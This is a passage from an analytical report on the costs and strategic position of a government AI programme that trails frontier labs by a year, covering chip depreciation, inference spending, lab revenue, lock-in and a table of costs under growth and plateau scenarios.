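Even if a follower trains an equally good model after progress slows, it may not be able to run it as cheaply. Matsuoka compares a company that buys new chips with one whose older chips are already paid off. In 2026 the newcomer's costs are 3.2 times as high for the same amount of data moved through memory, which largely determines how fast a model can answer. The gap narrows to about 1.9 times in 2027, when better chips arrive, then widens to three times or more by 2030 as the established companies pay off their newer chips too.

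That advantage belongs to whoever owns the data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs, so Google and Meta may benefit more. Large customers also get scarce parts first. Chen (2026) reports in *Samsung* that the company is moving 60–70% of its memory capacity into binding multi-year contracts. This will leave less for a government that starts buying late.

More chips can also improve a model's answers by letting it work on each problem for longer. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues found that about half of the measured progress on GPQA Diamond was associated with higher spending on inference. The cost of running frontier models on benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even as any given score became cheaper to reach. A public programme that matched a lab's model but had a tenth of its chips would still be behind on the hardest problems.

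Revenue would help the leaders as well. Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $47 billion in May 2026. If it no longer had to train a more expensive model every year, it could use some of that money to cut prices below what a government pays to run its own model. The leaders would also keep their user feedback and private data after methods stopped improving. A government's own records, such as those from hospitals or courts, would help it mainly in public services.

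The leaders' political position may last longest. *Meek Models* warns that a period of large advantage lets small groups accumulate power and influence. By the time a follower catches up, ministries may have built their systems around a leading lab's products, and that lab may have helped write the rules that new developers must follow.

A plateau may also be temporary. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that if scaling reaches its limits, further progress may require a sharp break with today's training methods. A lab that found a new method could keep it secret and pull ahead again, just after a public programme had paid full price to catch up.

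### Four paths for a programme one year behind

The table starts from a $1.5 billion frontier run and assumes that the follower knows the labs' methods. In the accelerated cases, d is 9 instead of 3, as it would be if chips and methods both improved twice as fast. If only methods improved twice as fast, d would be about 6.4, and the run in the second row would cost about $97 million.

| Path of progress | Final run with a one-year lag | Saving | What the lag costs |
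|---|---|---|---|
| Steady (f = 2.4, d = 3) | $210 million | 86% | A seventh of the leaders' effective compute |
| Acceleration (f = 2.4, d = 9) | $69 million | 95% | 1/22 of the leaders' effective compute |
| Plateau in spending only (f = 1, d = 3) | $500 million | 67% | A third of the leaders' effective compute |
| Complete plateau (f = 1, d = 1) | $1.5 billion | None | Nothing, once the programme has paid |
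| Two years of acceleration, then a complete plateau | $400 million just before the stop, $8.6 billion a year after it | 95%, then none | 1/22 of the leaders' effective compute until the programme can pay the full price |

The discount from lagging equals the gap in effective compute, so a government that wants to be close to the leaders should hope for a plateau, even though acceleration would make its programme cheaper.

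The last path is the hardest to budget for. Two more years of growth would raise the price of a frontier run to $8.6 billion. A programme that had been paying $400 million to stay a year behind would have to pay 22 times as much for the next year of progress. If its budget stayed the same, it would need more than twenty years to save up for one frontier run, and until then its model would have 1/22 of the leaders' effective compute. Including other R&D compute at the usual ratio, parity would cost over $50 billion, though a follower might need fewer experiments once the best methods were settled and widely known.

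The leaders' advantage would have been largest just before progress stopped, and a year may be long enough for them to sign the contracts and win the customers that keep them ahead. A cheap programme alone gives little protection to a government that fears this scenario. The government would also need a team that can manage a much larger training run, and an agreement with its finance ministry on what would justify paying for one.
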